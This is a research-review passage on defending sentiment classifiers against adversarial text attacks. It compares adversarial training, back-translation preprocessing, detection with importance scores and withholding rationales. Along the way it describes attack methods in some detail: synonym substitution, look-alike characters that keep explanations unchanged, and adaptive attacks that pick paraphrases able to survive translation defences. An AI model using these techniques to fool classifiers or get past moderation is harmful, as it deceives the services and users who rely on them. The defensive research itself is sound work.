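A company that runs a sentiment classifier can train it to resist attacks, clean up each text before classifying it, look for signs of tampering, or show less of the explanation. Researchers have mostly tested the first three, using attacks that replace single words or characters. None of the tests below includes an attack that paraphrases the spans in a rationale, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a defence would stop such an attack.

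### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training attacks the classifier, adds the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and trains the classifier again. This is slow because an attack may need hundreds of queries per review. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) therefore introduced a faster attack called A2T, which ranks words by their gradients and replaces them with synonyms. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Most of the time saved came from ranking words by gradient instead of by deletion.

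They trained BERT once on ordinary reviews, then three more times with attacked versions of about a fifth of the reviews added. These are the success rates of five attacks before and after that extra training:

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
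| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

All five attacks replace single words, as does a sixth that was also tested. The training helped on long IMDB reviews, but on MR sentences it made little difference except against A2T and, to a lesser extent, PSO.

The retrained BERT correctly classified 94% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the original BERT. But when TextFooler attacked the retrained model, it succeeded 66% of the time. Retraining had fixed most of the weaknesses TextFooler found at first, but TextFooler then found others. A defence can therefore look much stronger than it is if researchers test it only on texts altered to fool the original model.

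For comparison, Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on reviews translated into German and back. This lowered A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1% on IMDB, but by less than two percentage points on MR and Yelp. Such training might help more against paraphrases, which they didn't test, though they used ordinary back-translations rather than ones chosen because they fooled the classifier.

Training with A2T also seems to have made LIME's explanations of BERT more faithful. Yoo and Qi deleted up to ten of the words LIME ranked highest and measured the average drop in the model's confidence, a metric similar to comprehensiveness. With A2T, this drop increased from 7.8 to 10.7 on IMDB and slightly on MR and Yelp. More faithful explanations are good for users, but they also help attackers choose which words to change.

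### Training for consistent reasons

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, argue that a robust model should give a text and its attacked version the same label for the same reasons. In their example, a model labels a film review positive because of the word "clever". After an attack replaces that word, the model still predicts "positive", but now because of "cinema", which expresses no opinion. When an attack replaces "dull" with "pesky" in a negative review, the model relies on "cinema" again and gets the label wrong.

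Their method, FLAT, gives every word in the vocabulary an importance score $\phi$ between 0 and 1, which controls how strongly the word influences the classifier. When an attack replaces the words $x_i$ with $x'_i$, training adds the penalty

$$\gamma \sum_i |\phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i}|,$$

where $\gamma$ sets its weight. If "fantastic" scores 0.9 and "marvelous" 0.4, the penalty is $0.5\gamma$, and training pushes the two scores together. These scores are part of the model, unlike attributions from LIME or SHAP, and a word has the same score in every sentence.

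Under attack by TextFooler, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 3.8% without a defence, 23.3% with ordinary adversarial training and 28.4% with FLAT. On SST-2 the figures were 4.7%, 5.6% and 12.4%. Even with FLAT, then, TextFooler fooled BERT on most texts. FLAT's penalty seems to matter, because removing it from a recurrent network lowered accuracy under attack on SST-2 from 17.8% to 10.0%.

FLAT also made explanations more consistent. For BERT on IMDB, 38% of the five most important words according to integrated gradients stayed the same after an attack, counting synonyms as the same word. The figure was 33% without a defence and 25% with ordinary adversarial training, so a model trained to keep its predictions the same may still rely on different words after an attack.

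Chen and Ji limited FLAT to word substitution. Extending it to paraphrases would be difficult because the penalty compares each word with its replacement. When "an absolute delight to watch" becomes "simply a treat to look at", five words become six, and although "delight" corresponds to "treat", "absolute" corresponds only loosely to "simply". The closest test to this kind of edit used CLARE, which can insert and merge words as well as replace them. FLAT raised BERT's after-attack accuracy against CLARE from 0.9% to 5.3%.

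### Training to classify and explain together

*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) presents AT-BMC, a single model trained to label reviews and mark rationales. Its classifier uses the whole review, so it isn't a select-then-predict model. A separate part then marks the rationale, based on the review and the predicted label. This part learns from rationales that people marked, so its output may reflect what a person would mark more than what the classifier relied on. Two annotators judged the rationales relevant to the label in 45 of 50 film reviews, but this measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

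AT-BMC has two kinds of adversarial training. The first changes names, places and numbers, and expands or contracts names, but only outside the human rationale. Changes like these can matter. In one favourable review, swapping the names of actors and characters and changing the year 1940 to 988 took an ordinary BERT classifier from 100% positive to 80% negative. The second kind makes small changes $\delta$ to the numerical representations of the words and trains the model on the most harmful ones it finds:

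$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x + \delta), y).$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on the correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Only this second kind affects the words in the rationale, and shifting their representations slightly is very different from replacing them with a new phrase.

Li and colleagues tested the model against three attacks on 100 film reviews. TextBugger misspells or replaces words, while the other two attacks only replace them.

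| Attack | Success rate, BERT | Success rate, AT-BMC | After-attack accuracy, BERT → AT-BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98.9% | 57.7% | 1% → 22% |
| TextBugger | 90.0% | 26.9% | 9% → 38% |
| PWWS | 96.7% | 26.9% | 3% → 38% |

The paper's main robustness result is the fall in PWWS's success rate from 96.7% to 26.9%, but the lower figure doesn't fit the model's reported accuracy of 94%. PWWS left 38 reviews correctly classified, so with a 26.9% success rate, the model must have classified only 52 correctly before the attack. The TextFooler figures also imply 52. If the model had classified 94 correctly, the success rates would have been 60% for PWWS and 77% for TextFooler.

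The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The model may have malfunctioned in this test. A classifier that gives almost every review the same label gets about half of them right, and it is hard to attack because rewording rarely changes its answer. AT-BMC may well be more robust than BERT, but these figures don't reliably show by how much.

### Translating the text before classifying it

The company can also use back-translation as a defence by applying it to each incoming review before classifying it. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, tested this on film-review sentences that six attacks had altered to fool BERT. They translated each sentence through Spanish, German and French separately. On average, at least one of the three translations undid the attack for over 66% of the sentences. The defence worked best against TextFooler and worst against BAE.

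A company couldn't expect to stop 66% of attacks this way, because it wouldn't know which of the three translations to trust. With any single language, about half of TextFooler's sentences still fooled BERT. The company could instead flag a review whenever a translation gets a different prediction from the original, but the experiments on Bangla comments suggest that this would flag many honest reviews.

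Translation probably removes these attacks because they depend on exact wording. A synonym attack tries many substitutes for a word and keeps an unusual one that makes the classifier err. The translator tends to replace that substitute with more common wording, which the classifier is more likely to handle correctly.

This should work less well on an attack that is already a back-translation. Its wording is the kind that translators produce, so translating it through the same language again may not change it. Suppose a text comes back unchanged with probability $r$, and a changed version still fools the classifier with probability $q$. The attack then survives with probability

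$$r + (1 - r)q.$$

As an invented example, suppose an attack always survives when the defence leaves the sentence unchanged, and survives with probability $q = 0.5$ when the defence changes it. If the defence leaves a sentence with odd synonyms unchanged 10% of the time, the attack survives 55% of the time. If it leaves a back-translated sentence unchanged 60% of the time, the attack survives 80% of the time.

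Attackers can also plan for the defence. Bhandari and Chen modified three of the attacks to translate each candidate and reject it if the translation no longer fools BERT. The new versions succeeded 60% to 75% as often as the originals. The added step also helped with languages the attack hadn't used. When TextFooler checked its candidates in two of the three languages, 67% to 74% still fooled BERT after translation through the third, compared with about 51% for ordinary TextFooler.

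As written, the algorithm returns the translated text, not the version before translation. If the experiments did the same, these survival rates are the closest available evidence of how the defence handles text that has already been back-translated.

An attacker may not need the extra step. If a service translates every review before classifying it, the labels it returns already reflect the translation, so an attacker who keeps submitting paraphrases until the label flips will end up with one that survives translation. Choosing the language at random for each request would make this harder, but it would also make the labels of some honest reviews change from one request to the next.

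### Using importance scores to detect attacks

Explanations can also help defenders. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses importance scores to detect altered text. GPS ranks the words by gradient, then masks each of the top 20 in turn and measures how much the model's numerical representation of the text changes. A word's sensitivity is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the representations with and without the mask.

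A small neural network takes the importance and sensitivity scores, in the order of the words, and classifies the text as an attack or not. Masking a word moved the representation by an average of 0.028 in attacked texts, twice the average of 0.014 in ordinary ones.

GPS was tested on IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews and news articles, with two classifiers and three attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, while DeepWordBug changes characters. Across the 18 combinations, GPS's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% and averaged 88.5%. When it masked random words instead of important ones, the average was 77.5%. The importance ranking probably helps by leading GPS to the altered words. In Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, the 20 top-ranked words included more than 80% of the altered ones.

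GPS hasn't been tested on paraphrases, and it can do poorly on unfamiliar attacks. When Tuck and Verma trained it on DeepWordBug and tested it on BERT-Attack, its F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65. Fluent paraphrases may also lack the odd words that make other attacks stand out. But Tuck and Verma suggest that attacked texts are unstable because they lie close to the boundary between two labels, which could also be true of paraphrases.

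The detector's flags would also be less reliable on a real website, where few reviews are attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews are attacks, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of honest reviews. It catches 90 attacks but also flags 990 honest reviews, so only one flag in twelve is correct. That might be good enough for choosing which reviews a person should check, but not for rejecting reviews automatically.

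GPS needs access to the model's weights, which the company has and most attackers don't. The company can also use importance scores without showing them to outsiders.

### Attacks that leave the explanation unchanged

*AdvChar*, by Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, presents an attack designed to get past a person who checks whether the explanation looks wrong. The attack ranks words using the explanation the system displays, then replaces characters in the most important words with similar-looking ones, such as a Ukrainian "є" for an "e". It stops when the label flips, or ends without success if the order of importance has changed too much.

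On SST-2, the attack succeeded 65% of the time on average with SHAP explanations, 70% with LIME and 73% with gradients, while changing only about two characters per sentence. With SHAP, the important words before and after the attack had an overlap of 0.57 to 0.70, where 1 means identical. TextBugger's overlap was 0.28 to 0.36 across the explanation methods. Similar explanations therefore don't show that a text is safe.

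If "delight" remains the most important word after the attack flips the label to negative, a word of praise is marked as the main reason for a negative prediction. A reader who compares the marked words with the label might notice the mismatch, but software that checks only whether the same words are marked would not.

AdvChar is also a rare example of an attack designed to use only the label and a displayed explanation. With LIME, it averaged 18 queries per SST-2 sentence, compared with 38 for TextBugger and 172 for TextFooler. TextBugger succeeded about as often as AdvChar, and TextFooler somewhat more often, at 78%. The 18 queries evidently exclude the many that LIME itself makes on altered copies of the sentence, which makes sense if the service supplies the explanation. But Abdukhamidov and colleagues didn't test the same character changes in random order, so it is unclear how much the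 explanation helped.

Converting look-alike characters back to ordinary letters cut the attack's success rate against BERT to 14%, and adversarial training cut it to 24%. The first defence would not work against paraphrases, because they contain only ordinary letters.

A company might do better to show users one method's explanation and privately check another's. When AdvChar kept LIME's explanations of SST-2 sentences similar, the overlap in SHAP's explanations was only 0.11 to 0.14. However, different methods often mark different words in ordinary text too, so the company would first need to know how much the methods normally disagree.

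In *SoK*, a review of explanations in computer security, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) tried a similar check on images, measuring how widely the attributions were spread over each one. On one collection of small photographs, this caught 93.5% of attacks, and 99.6% of the images it flagged were attacks. The check worked when the attributions came from plain gradients, but integrated gradients didn't separate attacked images from ordinary ones. A security expert they interviewed warned that an attacker could design attacks to produce the expected spread.

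### The case for showing less

Withholding the explanation denies the attacker a list of words to target and may make it harder to build a surrogate. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues of attacks on explanations and attacks that use them, describes an experiment by Milli and colleagues on copying an image classifier. With gradient explanations, 10 queries were enough to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 when the attacker saw only labels. In another experiment, by Yan and colleagues, explanations reduced the number of queries by 25%. Both results are for images, and a few marked words reveal much less than a full set of gradients.

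Explanations can also expose private data. Bhusal and colleagues warn that attackers can use them to reconstruct much of a dataset. This matters less for public film reviews than for medical records, but a company might use the same explanation software for both.

Pachl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations are too useful to give up. They recommend revealing to each group of users only what it needs to know, and reserving detailed explanations for authorised people. They also recommend digital signatures, which show whether somebody has altered an explanation. Signatures don't help here, because an attacker who uses the rationale wants it to be genuine.

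One way to reveal less is to mark sentences instead of words. Take a 200-word review made up of ten 20-word sentences, one of which determines the label. An attacker who sees probabilities can rank the words by leave-one-out deletion:

| What the service shows with the probability | Queries needed to rank the words |
|---|---|
| The important words | 0 |
| The important sentence | 20 |
| No explanation | 200 |

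Marking the important sentence instead of the important words gives the attacker less detail but still saves them 90% of the ranking queries. An attacker who back-translates whole sentences may not need the individual words. When the text is a single 20-word sentence, marking it gives the attacker no new information, but withholding the important words adds only 20 queries.

A service could also show the explanation once and not update it when someone submits a slightly different version of the same review. The explanation would be out of date after the attacker's first change. But the service would have to recognise paraphrases as versions of the same text, and honest writers who revise a review wouldn't get an updated explanation either. Adding random errors to the explanation would be worse, because it would mislead users as well as attackers.

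### The case against withholding

The main objection to withholding explanations is that attackers can find the important words in other ways, such as deleting words and checking how the prediction changes, or using a surrogate model. Withholding them therefore mostly increases the number of queries an attacker needs, and in TextFooler's attacks on BERT, ranking the words took only a small share of the total queries.

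Withholding the probabilities may be more effective than withholding the explanation. LimeAttack, which used only labels, needed about 16 times as many queries as TextFooler, which used probabilities, to succeed about as often against BERT on MR sentences. The two attacks differ in other ways, so probabilities may not account for the whole gap. A service that hides the marked words but displays "91% positive" may reveal the more useful information. Limiting the number of queries would make both label-only and probability-based attacks harder.

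Hiding explanations also hurts honest users. A moderator can't see whether the classifier misread a joke, and an outside auditor can't easily find out that it treats "film" as praise. The company's own developers could keep access and look for weaknesses like this, but outsiders would have to trust the company to do so.

### What EU law requires

European law limits how far some companies can withhold explanations. Pachl and colleagues cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the AI Act as reasons for companies to adopt explanation methods. When software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, the GDPR entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

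Article 13 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 86 lets people ask those organisations to explain a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and the main elements of those decisions.

Labelling a film review positive or negative would rarely have such effects. But if an employer used the sentiment of customer reviews to decide which workers to dismiss, those workers could have a right to an explanation. Neither law requires the explanation to consist of marked words, or requires a company to show it to everyone who submits a text. A company could therefore explain a decision to the affected worker without displaying a rationale after every query.

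### Evidence from deployed systems

Nobody seems to have documented an attack on a deployed text classifier that used its explanations. Pachl and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications and describe hypothetical attacks on credit scoring, fraud detection and hospital systems, but the attack results they report come from research experiments.

This is weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened. The survey covers work up to March 2024 and is incomplete even for that period. It lists only two studies that used explanations to change predictions about text, and it omits both LimeAttack and Explain2Attack. Academic papers are also unlikely to report real attacks. A successful paraphrase looks like an ordinary review, and even a company that discovered one might not be able to tell whether the attacker had used the explanation.
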